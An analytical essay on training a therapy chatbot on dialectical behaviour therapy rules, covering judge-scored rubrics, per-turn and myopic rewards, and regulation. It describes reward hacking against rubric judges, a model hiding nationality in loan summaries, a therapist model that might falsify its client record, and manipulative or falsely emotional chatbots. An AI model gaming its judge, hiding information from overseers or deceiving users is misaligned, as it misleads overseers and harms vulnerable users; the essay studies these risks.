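The table sorts some of DBT's rules by how much a judge would need to see to notice a breach. Most of the rules come from Harned and colleagues' checklist manual.

| The judge must see | Rule | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Irreverence must not be mean-spirited | "Obviously you don't want to get better." |
| The reply alone | V4 must name a specific cause | "You have BPD, so of course emotions are hard." |
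| The reply alone | A both-and statement must join two things in tension | "You feel very sad and you feel very afraid." |
| The conversation so far | Use V5, not V4, when the present situation explains the response | Puts grief over a breakup down to old rejections |
| The conversation so far | No extra validation straight after behavior that it maintains | Turns tender whenever she reports cutting |
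| The conversation so far | Ask again after a refusal | Drops the subject after one "no" |
| The conversation so far | Save irreverence for when the two are stuck | Opens with a wisecrack |
| The whole session | Balance acceptance and change | Pushes for an hour with hardly any validation |
| The whole session | Divide the time by priority | Leaves three missed groups to the last few minutes |
| The whole session | Set at least one task to do outside therapy | Ends on "maybe you could try mindfulness" |
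| Facts outside the transcript | Reward progress with something this client values | Praises a client who hates praise |
| Facts outside the transcript | Sound warm, but not overly soothing | Says the right words in a cold voice |
| Facts outside the transcript | Tie pressure to agreed goals | Presses for something she never wanted |
| Facts outside the transcript | Follow the suicide procedure after any self-harm | Starts with her job, unaware of Thursday's overdose |

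Several rules can be only partly scored from a single reply. A judge can often tell from the reply whether a therapist used a strategy badly, but hardly ever whether the client needed it. For example, a judge can recognize a cruel joke without context, but even a kind and funny joke may be a mistake if the therapist and client weren't stuck, which the judge can't tell without the earlier conversation. A single reply also doesn't show that a therapist left out a strategy the client needed. A judge that saw only single replies would therefore mark down therapists who use strategies clumsily but pass those who are too timid to use them.

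The rule about validating straight after harmful behavior is also harder to classify than the table suggests. A scorer can see from the conversation that the therapist responded tenderly to a report of cutting, but the evidence that tenderness keeps the cutting going may come from a chain analysis done two months earlier.

The problem of voice mostly disappears for a text chatbot, because the judge reads exactly what the client reads. Developers can give the judge other outside facts in a file. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model on simulated clinical cases, always gives the judge the true details of the case. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) comes closer to scoring single replies in therapy, though it trains a model to play the client. At each turn, four counselors scored three possible replies, partly by comparing them with a written profile of the client. Their agreement, corrected for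 chance, was .73, and their scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, became the reward. It is probably easier to judge whether a reply fits a profile than whether a therapist should have pushed harder.

The judge should work from the same client file as the model. Suppose only the judge's file includes the fact that Dana jokes when she is ashamed, and the model has had no chance to find this out. The judge would mark down a confrontation that was reasonable given the information the model had. Such scores would train the model on how the developers usually write such clients rather than on how to read Dana.

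### Criteria as rewards

Developers already train models on sets of written criteria, which they call rubrics. In the simple version in *RubricArmor* (2026), a judge model marks each of *m* criteria 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the share of passes:

*s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ) / *m*

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) allows criteria to have different weights. It notes that the usual reward for a math problem, 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, is a rubric with a single criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reward-based training to tasks with no right answer to check against, which include therapy.

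Gains from training on pass-or-fail criteria can be modest and may not last. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model was trained on instructions that each had about seven such criteria. Its average score rose from .774 to .825 by the third pass through the data, then fell during the next two.

The closest precedent for DBT comes from CBT. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to score well on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to rate human therapists. The model held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, and a judge model rated each finished conversation from 0 to 6 on each skill. The judge also deducted points for four kinds of safety failure, such as not addressing a crisis. In human experts' ratings, the model's average skill rose from .15 to .57 of the maximum, and its rate of safety violations fell from .38 to .20.

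Training on a therapy's own scale can evidently work, at least with simulated patients. But Huang and colleagues gave each conversation a single score, shared by the therapist's five replies, because the scale was designed for whole sessions. They also rewarded only the nine of the scale's eleven skills on which human raters agreed at least moderately. One of the two they left out was guided discovery, questioning that leads a client to re-examine a belief, where agreement was only .23. Guided discovery is perhaps the closest thing in CBT to DBT's pressure for change. A DBT team that kept only its most reliable criteria might likewise drop those that measure pressure for change, and so lose the balance.

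The relative weights of skill and safety also matter. In Huang and colleagues' formula, each skill can add up to 1 point and each safety failure subtracts 0.1. One step up the 0-to-6 scale on a single skill adds about 0.17, so a model that ignored a crisis could more than make up the lost points by setting slightly better homework. Safety improved anyway, but the rule in *Doctor-R1* seems better for suicidal clients because it gives an unsafe turn the maximum penalty, whatever else the turn does well.

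### A score for each turn

To score single replies by DBT's rules, a judge could read the conversation up to and including one reply and then give a mark for each criterion:

| | Used well | Used badly | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Not needed | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The score for the reply at turn *t* is the sum of its marks over all *n* criteria:

*S*(*t*) = *s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)

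Existing scales use a similar scheme. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had language models rate real sessions of CBT for people with psychosis on a 60-item scale. Each item is coded for whether the therapist rightly included, rightly left out or wrongly left out a strategy. The paper counts the first two codes alike, much as Harned and colleagues do. The turn score instead gives 0 for a strategy rightly left out, so a session where few strategies are needed doesn't gain points for omitting the rest, as it does on the DBT checklist.

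The larger difference is the −1 for doing something well that the client didn't need. Harned and colleagues usually give a point for any strategy the therapist used sufficiently, with a few exceptions such as using V4 in place of V5. In training, that would encourage a model to put every strategy into every reply. It could add some validation, a joke, a both-and statement and a request for commitment each time without losing points.

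Taken literally, though, the penalty would discourage harmless kindness and produce a very terse therapist. Judges would have to apply it only where the rules give a reason to hold back, such as when a reply is irreverent with a client who isn't stuck, or keeps comforting a client who has already taken the comfort in.

"Needed" also has to mean something different for a turn than for a session. The checklist requires V5 in every session, but a judge that required it in every turn would train a model to tell people in every reply that anyone would feel that way. Someone has to turn each such requirement into a cue for when a turn needs it. The cue for V5, for example, could be that a client condemns herself for a reaction most people would have. The manual's examples help, but the cues would be new rules, and the existing evidence on raters' agreement doesn't cover them.

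Adding up the marks is fair if training compares several replies to the same message. The client's needs are then the same for every reply, so no reply can score higher just because the client needed more.

The judge's method makes some difference to its accuracy. Pillai and colleagues got their best results when a model took six related items at a time and quoted the relevant passages, then assessed them, then decided. Its balanced accuracy was .72, where guessing would give .50. It scored .67 when it decided first and explained afterward, and .65 when a second model criticized its work before a final revision. For DBT, the judge could quote the cue as well as the strategy, which would at least show why it thought the client needed confronting. Quoting might also reduce what *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit, high marks for something the reply doesn't contain.

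### Scoring Dana's session

Two sensible judges using the same criteria could score three of the therapist's replies to Dana very differently. The table omits criteria that both judges would score 0.

| Reply | Criterion | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2: "I'm not laughing, Dana…" | Stays on the highest-priority problem | +1 | +1 |
| | Confrontation | +1 | −1 |
| | V3 | 0 | −1 |
| Turn 4: "Anyone would dread going back…" | V5 | +1 | +1 |
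| | Chain analysis | +1 | +1 |
| | Challenging a harmful thought | 0 | −1 |
| Turn 8: "Then maybe you should drop the class…" | Persisting after "I can't" | +1 | +1 |
| | Irreverence | +1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **+6** | **0** |

In turn 2, Judge A thinks Dana's joke calls for confrontation, while Judge B thinks it hides shame and calls for V3. This disagreement changes the score by three points because Judge B thinks the confrontation was wrong and V3 was missing.

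In turn 4, both judges like the therapist's validation and the return to the subject of Tuesday. But Dana has just called herself pathetic, and Harned and colleagues say the therapist should challenge a thought like that when it recurs and fills the client with shame. Judge B thinks Dana's thought meets both conditions. Judge A has heard it only once and thinks the therapist had something more urgent to do.

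In turn 8, Judge A sees Dana rejecting every idea, as she did last week. Judge B points out that she came up with two ideas within seconds, and that the therapist could have just asked which one she minded less.

The two judges disagree four times, each time about whether Dana needed the strategy. Neither thinks the therapist carried anything out badly. An invented example can't show how often judges would disagree this way, but it fits the earlier evidence that raters find it harder to agree on the balance than on whether a therapist reviewed the homework.

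Developers could average the two judges' marks. For confrontation in turn 2, the average is 0, so training would neither encourage nor discourage confronting a client at such a moment. That seems right while experts disagree. Letting the judges read turn 3 would settle their disagreement, but it would give them hindsight that Dana's therapist didn't have.

### Switching by the phrase, balancing by the hour

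Linehan lets a therapist alternate between validation and pressure for change phrase by phrase. Harned and colleagues judge balance over the whole session and fail a therapist who alternates rapidly and chaotically. It seems that a judge scoring single replies must choose between these two standards.

Scoring each turn removes part of the conflict. A therapist gains points for each needed change and loses a point for each unneeded strategy. The judge can then penalize chaotic alternation one badly timed reply at a time, without counting how often the therapist switched.

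But a session can go wrong even when every reply is defensible. A client might be upset about her sister, then her landlord, then her sister again. Each time she needs some validation and gets it, but the hour ends without anyone mentioning her overdose last week.

A running record could help the judge detect this. Just before turn 8, Dana's record might show that she and the therapist have discussed the missed groups from the start, that the therapist has confronted her once and validated her once, and that she has rejected two ideas and hasn't yet committed to anything. With such a record, the judge could apply some whole-session rules to the next reply. For example, if the session is nearly over and the client has no task to practice, the next reply should give her one.

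Time can work the same way. Suppose a session has room for *T* replies, the therapist has given *k* of them, and the most important problem needs at least *m* replies, of which it has had *d*. The therapist can't put the problem off any longer once

*T* − *k* ≤ *m* − *d*

If a session has 60 replies and a problem needs 20 of them but has had none, this happens after reply 40. The developers would have to choose *m*, because DBT's rules don't specify it. Chatbot conversations also have no fixed length, and a user can leave at any moment, which is a good reason to reward a chatbot for raising the most important problem early.

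The record has to be accurate. In *DMT-CBT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping a structured record of the client's state across simulated CBT sessions preserved this information more faithfully than extracting it afterward. A separate model should keep the record, because the therapist model might learn to write "client fully committed" to avoid having to ask about obstacles, much as the model in the programming experiment wrote tests that its program would easily pass.

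Linehan never said how much validation is enough, so even a judge with an accurate record showing that the therapist has validated Dana once still has to make the central judgment of whether once was too little. And when the therapist confronted Dana in turn 2, the validation that balanced it hadn't happened yet. At that point, a judge could only assess whether the session could still turn out balanced, and early in a session it nearly always could. A judge can therefore use the record to settle most questions about order and some about time, but a final rating of balance has to wait until the session ends.

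### Rewarding a reply for its expected worth

The per-turn score fits the kind of myopic training that Farquhar and colleagues propose in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the scores that later replies can be expected to earn:

*r*(*t*) + E[γ*r*(*t*+1) + γ²*r*(*t*+2) + …]

Here E means the average over the ways the conversation might continue. *MONA* replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's opinion:

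*r*ᴵ(*t*) + *r*ᴬ(*t*)

The first term, *r*ᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, *r*ᴬ, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the reply will improve the rest of the conversation. In practice a single score can cover both terms, and *S*(*t*) could be that score.

Farquhar and colleagues call a turn of dialogue a natural size for one step, and advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. Treating a turn as one step suits DBT because a validating phrase and the demand that follows it usually come in the same turn.

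Myopic training matters here because the turn score rewards meeting needs, so under ordinary training a model can earn more by creating them. Suppose a client is calm and has no particular needs. An ordinary question scores 0, and so does the reply after it. A needless scolding scores −1, but it leaves her ashamed, and the next reply can then earn three points by validating her, repairing the damage and returning to the problem. With γ at 0.9, the scolding earns a total of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so ordinary training would favor it. Myopic training counts only the immediate scores, 0 and −1, so it favors the question, though the model might still scold people for some other reason.

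This protection fails if the approval depends on results. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants than for others. Myopic training didn't teach it to do this, except when the researchers based their approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from each summary.

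In therapy, the equivalent would be to continue each conversation with a simulated client and approve a reply if the client ends up well. This would reward the model for whatever works on the simulated client, including methods no clinician would accept if they understood them.

### The case for using DBT's rules

Farquhar and colleagues think it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful a step is, without needing to know how to complete the whole task. DBT's rules offer such predictions for when a client's own reaction would be misleading, and clinicians can read and correct them. If a model starts confronting clients too often, someone can find the criterion responsible and change it, which is much harder with a score learned from thousands of client ratings.

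Some evidence suggests that the predictions are right on the whole. Clients attempted suicide less often and were less likely to drop out after sessions that followed the manual more closely, even though therapists followed it more closely with clients who were doing badly. The most important outcomes are also rare and slow to appear, and nobody should let a model learn about suicide by trial and error.

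The predictions may not need to be very accurate, either. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts in a simple simulation of a program pushing blocks around a grid. The program could still learn the intended behavior, although it had to look more steps ahead when the forecasts were worse. Therapy with Dana is very different from pushing blocks, and looking further ahead there would reward scolding again. With the numbers above, counting one extra turn is enough to do so.

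Limiting a model to strategies that its overseers understand can rule out good ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that their method would have found a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. With suicidal clients, that limitation may be acceptable. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they would rather watch for bad behavior and correct it. But they make an exception for a safety property so important that even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, and a therapist's handling of suicide risk might plausibly qualify.

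### The case for waiting to see what happens

Some of DBT's rules can't be applied without knowing what happened next. Harned and colleagues define reinforcement by its effect. They count humor as irreverence only if it helped to get the client unstuck, and they want informal exposure to continue until the client has learned something. A judge that reads no further than the therapist's reply can only predict whether a joke will help, so it would apply these rules without some of the evidence that Harned and colleagues expected raters to have.

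The rules may also be wrong, or right only on average. In the Canadian trial, psychiatrists who didn't follow Linehan's rules got results about as good as DBT's. A judge applying those rules would presumably have marked down many of their replies. Scoring replies by the rules can't show whether the rules are right, because the scores would be the same whether or not patients got better.

Research on emotional support gives some reason to judge a reply by more than its immediate effect. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a reply's value often becomes visible only several turns later. They trained models on both how far each reply moved a simulated user toward having their emotional needs met and the progress that followed. On a test of emotional support, their largest model scored 68.9 before training and 84.2 after it. The same model scored 78.3 when trained by a method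 that used only the immediate changes, and 73.6 when trained on one total per conversation.

*EIBench* reports a similar result for firmness, where a reward based on users' feelings ought to do worst. In some of its scenarios, a simulated user pressures the model, which has to hold a boundary without driving the user away. All 15 models tested left the user in a worse state than at the start. The researchers then trained the weakest model on both the user's final state and the changes after each reply. Its score in these scenarios rose from −21.4 to +0.2, slightly better than any of the 15. When it was trained on the final state alone, its score rose only to −16.0.

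These results weaken the assumption that rewarding improved feelings must produce a model that gives in to users, but both projects measured the feelings of simulated users over at most 30 turns. Zhang and colleagues concede that such detailed feedback is hard to obtain in the real world. In *EIBench*, the reward for each reply is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, each divided by 100. If confronting Dana made her 20 points more upset and 10 points less trusting, turn 2 would earn −0.15, and the formula would not count the fact that she went to her group on Tuesday.

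It therefore makes most sense to score replies by the rules and use client outcomes to test the rules. Developers could keep the rules fixed while a model trains, follow real clients for some months afterward, and then revise any rule that seemed to make no difference. Some information about outcomes would then influence the approval, but slowly, and through people who could see what they were changing. Developers would have to vary some of the model's replies at random, within safe limits. Otherwise, validation could look harmful merely because the most distressed clients received the most of it.

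## What could go wrong if a model were trained on these rules?

A model trained on DBT's rules would learn to do whatever its judge rewards. If the judge misses things, or the rules leave something out, the model could score well and still treat people badly. A few of DBT's strategies may also be wrong for a chatbot to use, even if it followed Linehan's instructions perfectly.

### Learning never to confront

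Harned and colleagues give a therapist full marks for not confronting a client who doesn't need it. A judge that misses a client's need for confrontation will therefore give full marks for avoiding it. Suppose full marks are 1 point, a failure is 0, and the judge detects a real need with probability *s*. A model that never confronts anyone then averages 1 − *s* points when clients need confronting. If *s* = 0.3, that average is 0.7, so a model that does confront these clients scores higher only if the judge approves of more than 70% of its attempts.

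The turn-level score makes avoidance less attractive, because leaving a strategy out never earns a point. But it also takes off a point for confronting someone who, as far as the judge can tell, didn't need it. When a client really does need confronting, the scores are:

| What the model does | Judge notices the need (*s*) | Judge misses it (1 − *s*) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confronts well | +1 | −1 | 2*s* − 1 |
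| Never confronts | −1 | 0 | −*s* |

Confronting averages (2*s* − 1) − (−*s*) = 3*s* − 1 points more than never confronting, so it scores higher only when *s* is above one third. With *s* = 0.6, confronting averages +0.2 and never confronting averages −0.6, so the model learns to confront. With *s* = 0.3, confronting averages −0.4 and never confronting averages −0.3, so the model learns not to confront, even though every confrontation would have been right. These values of *s* are only illustrative.

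A judge can exceed one third on average and still fall below it in some situations. For example, it might detect 90% of the needs that follow an open threat but only 20% of those that follow a joke. If the two are equally common, *s* is 0.55 overall, but the model will still learn never to confront anyone who jokes.

The required *s* is also higher for a model that confronts clumsily. If it confronts well only half the time, *s* has to exceed one half, so the model might stop confronting before it learns to do it well.

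False alarms produce the opposite fault. By the same arithmetic, if the judge flags a need for confrontation in more than a third of the turns where there isn't one, training rewards needless confrontation. Developers could halve the penalty for unneeded confrontation, but this would lower both thresholds from a third to a fifth, reducing the first risk and increasing the second.

A better remedy is to test the judge before training, on moments where clinicians agree that the client needed confronting, and to report the results separately for each kind of cue. Judges may do well on the plainest cues, but a joke that hides danger is probably harder to detect. Huang and colleagues' judge flagged 90% of the cases that experts had marked, on yes-or-no labels common enough to test, but it also flagged many that the experts had not.

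A badly chosen reward can teach avoidance even if the judge makes no mistakes. *When Clients Stop Following* gives its counseling model 2.5 points for moving the session forward when the client's emotional score is above 70, and only 0.5 otherwise. A model trained this way can earn more points by cheering people up before it raises anything difficult.

### Sounding like DBT

Many validating replies open with "It makes sense that…", and a judge may come to reward the phrase regardless of what follows it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a weakness like this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model with a judge that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, words of blessing or praise of the model's own answer. A second judge without the bonus tracked real quality.

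In six of eight tests, the model learned to earn the bonus, and its training score kept rising while real quality stalled or fell. On a test of health questions, training with a judge that gave no bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a judge that rewarded certain words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with one that rewarded self-praise, it fell to 36.1, worse than with no training.

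The model found a feature sooner if good replies already tended to contain it. This is a problem for training on DBT's rules, because many good validating replies contain the phrase "makes sense".

Judges also make mistakes that nobody introduced deliberately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific criteria and had three stronger models check the judge's marks. With a weak judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

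The most common mistake was passing a reply that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. A judge making this mistake on DBT's four-part suicide procedure could pass a model that gets a promise from a client but never asks what might lead her to break it.

Even a perfect judge would not be enough. When the three checking models used the criteria, they preferred replies from the model trained with the strong judge on 86% of medical prompts. When they judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's replies on 78%. Training had made the replies more complete but also wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded a reply for containing something, and it is hard to list everything a reply should avoid. DBT's checklist similarly favors including things. Its −1 for unneeded strategies counters this, but covers only the excesses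 that someone thought of.

The case closest to DBT is more encouraging. In Huang and colleagues' CBT experiment, the judge's ratings rose by about as much as the human experts' did, so the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the judge. But the experts used the same scale as the judge, so they would have missed anything the scale leaves out.

Some rewards could train a model to parrot the user. The reward in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) includes the similarity in meaning between the therapist's reply and the user's message, so repeating the message word for word would earn the maximum on that part. A judge that is lax about V2 could also reward copying, since copying and accurate reflection look alike.

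False both-and statements are harder to catch. "Part of you wants to change, and part of you is scared to" joins two things in tension, as the rule requires, but it fits nearly every therapy client. Developers could test for this by putting such a sentence in another client's conversation. If the judge still passes it, the judge isn't checking whether the sentence is specific to the client. The same test would work for "makes sense" phrases.

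*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests a simple remedy, which is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick raises the score every time. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping similar criteria together helped further. For DBT, that would mean sometimes dropping V5, V6 and warmth at once, since one gushing sentence might satisfy a careless judge on all three. Developers should never drop the suicide procedure, so that skipping it always lowers the model's score.

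Developers also need to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely a model was to write a given reply with and without seeing the criteria. With the weak judge, the gap between the two likelihoods stopped shrinking at about the point where real quality peaked, while the training score kept rising.

### Irreverence toward the wrong person

A therapist's face and voice can show that a blunt remark is friendly. Harned and colleagues even count a raised eyebrow as irreverence. A text chatbot has only words to show this, and it may have been talking with the person for only ten minutes.

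Suppose a woman who keeps putting off a job application types, "whatever, I'll just disappear, problem solved." The model treats this as exaggeration and replies deadpan, "That won't get the form filled in." She may laugh if she meant giving up on the job, but if she meant suicide, the model has answered her disclosure with a joke. A therapist in the room would have been watching her when she said it. If she closes the app, the chatbot can't distinguish annoyance from danger.

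The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened its digital health advisers in November 2025 to discuss chatbots that deliver therapy. The advisers warned that these chatbots may miss cues that a human therapist would recognize, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also reports a warning from Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, that models can stay highly confident while failing to recognize that a question is wrong or impossible. A model's confidence that someone is only being dramatic may therefore be unreliable.

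Let *b* be the benefit of an irreverent reply to someone who is merely stuck, *h* the harm to someone in danger, and *p* the chance that she is in danger. The reply is worth sending only if (1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*, or

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, *p* has to be below 1%. The turn score gives −1 for a misjudged joke in either case, so it badly understates the risk.

Developers could leave irreverence out at first and still train the model to be direct. They would lose the benefit of irreverence, which nobody has measured separately. If they do include irreverence, they should probably keep its riskiest forms, such as calling a bluff, out of text conversations.

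### Treatment or manipulation?

DBT sometimes requires a therapist to punish a client's behavior. Under Harned and colleagues' checklist, a therapist fails if they don't use an aversive consequence when the behavior calls for one. A judge that followed the checklist faithfully would therefore push a chatbot to act coldly toward some users.

Some users would have come to depend on the model. The FDA's advisers listed overuse, dependence and unhealthy one-sided attachments among the risks. Becker had seen patients who wanted more contact with other people form attachments to chatbots that made this harder. Withdrawing warmth works by making someone afraid of losing a relationship, so it would work best on users with the fewest other relationships.

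A chatbot could turn cold toward a user when she skips the skills practice she had asked it to hold her to, which would serve her own goal. It could use the same technique when she says she is spending the evening with friends, which would serve a company that earns more when she stays online. A judge shown a single cold reply may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

One useful test is whether a technique still works once the client knows about it. Dana's therapist could say afterward, "I argued for quitting so that you'd tell me why not," and Dana's reasons would still be her own. Going through pros and cons and starting with a small step both pass easily. Door-in-the-face fails because it depends on the client believing that the first, large request was serious, so a chatbot that used it would be deceiving her, even if it did so for her own good.

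Consent could make some pressure legitimate, but only if the user knew which behavior leads to which response and agreed beforehand, at a calm moment. Ticking a box to accept "DBT-based support" would not be enough. She would also need to be able to refuse the pressure and keep the rest of the support, to change her mind later without the chatbot becoming less warm toward her, and to complain to someone other than the chatbot. Harned and colleagues already ask for some of this from human therapists, who must say what has to change before they suspend treatment.

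Even so, a person who is afraid of losing the chatbot can't refuse freely. For her, the safest rule is that the chatbot never withdraws warmth or cuts off contact as a punishment. This rule removes part of the treatment, since DBT reserves these measures for behavior so disruptive that there is no better behavior to reward, but a client whose behavior is that disruptive needs a human clinician anyway.

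The bond need not be harmful. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, told the FDA's advisers that some bond is expected and that a good design directs it toward treatment instead of companionship. A DBT chatbot could do this by sending the user to her skills group or to the friends she is seeing tonight.

### Can a chatbot be genuine?

Under V6, the therapist should be her usual self and treat the client as an equal. A chatbot can manage the parts of this that describe behavior. It can speak plainly, avoid a soothing nurse's tone, and tell a client that it thinks she could have handled a difficult situation.

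"I was disappointed that you left" is different because it reports a feeling. We don't know whether a language model has anything like disappointment, but training for V6 would reward the sentence whether or not it does. The client would therefore be wrong to take the sentence as evidence that she had let someone down.

Self-disclosure raises the problem in a cruder form. Harned and colleagues' examples include therapists mentioning their own trouble sleeping, their age, whether they have children, and even their vacation plans. A judge that rewarded these disclosures would train a model to lie. That habit would be dangerous in a field where, as two researchers told the FDA's advisers, many chatbots already falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

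DBT's rule that validation must be true resolves most of this problem. A chatbot shouldn't claim a feeling, a past or a body to sound closer to the client. It can replace "When you do X, I feel Y" with a statement about the work, such as "When every message is an insult, we don't get to the plan you asked for." It can also give its opinion as an opinion.

V6 would lose some of its force, because a therapist's honest reaction is valuable partly because it comes from a person who could have reacted differently and has some stake in the answer. The loss may be smaller for persuasion than for comfort, since Cheng and colleagues found that a machine-like style did not weaken a chatbot's influence on how people judged a conflict.

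The advisers wanted chatbots to make clear that they are not human therapists. One of them, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may have to limit what these systems do. If he is right, telling users "I'm an AI" isn't enough when the chatbot then talks like an old friend.

### What the rules take for granted

Linehan wrote her rules for a therapist with colleagues. Walsh, Ryan and Flynn interviewed 11 clinicians from three Irish teams for *Exploring dialectical behaviour therapy clinicians' experiences of team consultation meetings* (2018). The teams' weekly meetings focus more on what the therapist is doing than on the client's difficulties. Members agree in advance that they all make mistakes and that no one member has the whole truth. One clinician said she finds it easier to think about DBT's principles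 when the client isn't hers.

Walsh and colleagues cite a survey of 78 teams in which about 6% never held consultation meetings, and they found little research on how much the meetings help. A chatbot still needs a consultation team more than most therapists do, because a bad habit would affect all its users at once. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations each week and can change the criteria would come much closer to filling that role than a second copy of the model, which would probably share the habit.

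DBT clients can phone their therapist between sessions for coaching. A chatbot is easier to reach at three in the morning, but someone who gets both therapy and coaching from it has no one else to call.

The suicide procedure assumes even more about what the therapist can do. A chatbot can ask what happened, plan with the client and ask for a commitment, but it can't see whether she has thrown the pills away, or go and find her. In the trial of Therabot, software flagged possible crises, and people read every message and assessed the risk themselves when necessary. The FDA's advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient beforehand and agree on a plan in case she got worse.

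One adviser complained that nobody had settled whether the developer, the clinician or the patient is responsible for mistakes. Jacobson thought it should mainly be the developer when the tool itself causes the harm. Andrew Trister of the health company Verily observed that in practice liability usually falls on whoever deploys the tool.

A company would be misusing the checklist if it advertised "25 out of 26 for DBT adherence" based only on its own judge model's score. Harned and colleagues say that a checklist score from an observer without formal training on the longer scale doesn't show a therapist's actual adherence. They reserve high-stakes uses such as certification for trained observers.

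### What regulators have said

The FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. The US Government Accountability Office's November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* also reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. It warns that developers' claims to use therapeutic approaches can mislead people into expecting care comparable to a professional's. Developers of a chatbot trained on DBT's rules would be tempted to claim that it uses a therapeutic approach.

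The FDA's advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression and were more comfortable with it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe ones. This complicates training a chatbot on DBT's rules, because those rules best describe the people the advisers least wanted to use one unsupervised.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the evidence. Jacobson reported that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomized trial. Brooke Trainum, who directs practice policy at a professional association, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. The advisers wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list and data on how often a chatbot fails to notice danger.

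In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's approach of rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice (*GenAI*).

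Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada already ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Moen (2026), writing for an app company in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts eleven states whose laws on companion chatbots require crisis referrals and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI.

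A company can try to avoid medical regulation by calling its product a wellness app. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers that people use many such products as mental health tools regardless of how the makers market them. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing FDA rules cover them. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research center, objected that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. DBT's rules make her objection stronger, since they require the therapist to ask about self-harm even when the client would rather not mention it.

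### Choosing safeguards

The FDA paper's two measures of risk suggest how to limit a DBT chatbot. One possible division is:

| What the chatbot wants to do | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| Validate, ask questions, rehearse a skill | A clinician reads a sample of conversations |
| Ask again after a refusal, challenge a thought | A clinician reads the conversation within a day |
| Confront, or be irreverent | A clinician approves the reply first |
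| Respond to self-harm or suicidal intent | A clinician takes over |
| Withdraw warmth or suspend contact | The chatbot never does this |

The fourth row needs an exception. If someone is about to act on an urge to kill herself, the chatbot should emphatically tell her not to do it and get the clinician at the same time, because she would have no reply while it waited for the clinician.

Waiting for approval delays a reply, and a surprising remark doesn't work if it arrives ten minutes late. In practice, the third row would therefore rule out most irreverence except in live, supervised sessions. Approval also takes staff. One company head told the FDA's advisers that regulators would have to require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Trainum noted that people often ignore frequent alerts, which is a good reason to send clinicians only a few kinds of reply for approval.

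However, reviewing only the sharp replies would bring back the first problem. Clinicians would see every confrontation that went too far, but not the moments when the chatbot should have pressed and didn't. If their rejections were then used in training, the model would again learn that holding back is safe. Clinicians also need to read some conversations without sharp replies and mark where the chatbot should have pressed.

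Limiting a chatbot's use by risk level depends on recognizing the risk, and chatbots do this badly when a client hides her distress. The limits also exclude many of the people who can't get DBT at all. Excluding them seems the better mistake as long as nobody knows how often these models miss danger.

Developers could follow real clients for some months and use the results to revise the rules. This is also the last safeguard, provided that the results never enter the training signal, because a model can't learn to game a measure that never affects it. The results should cover self-harm, hospital stays, the clients' own goals and the people who stopped using the chatbot. If developers test twenty versions and release the one with the best results, they are indirectly training on those results, so they should keep some back for a final check.

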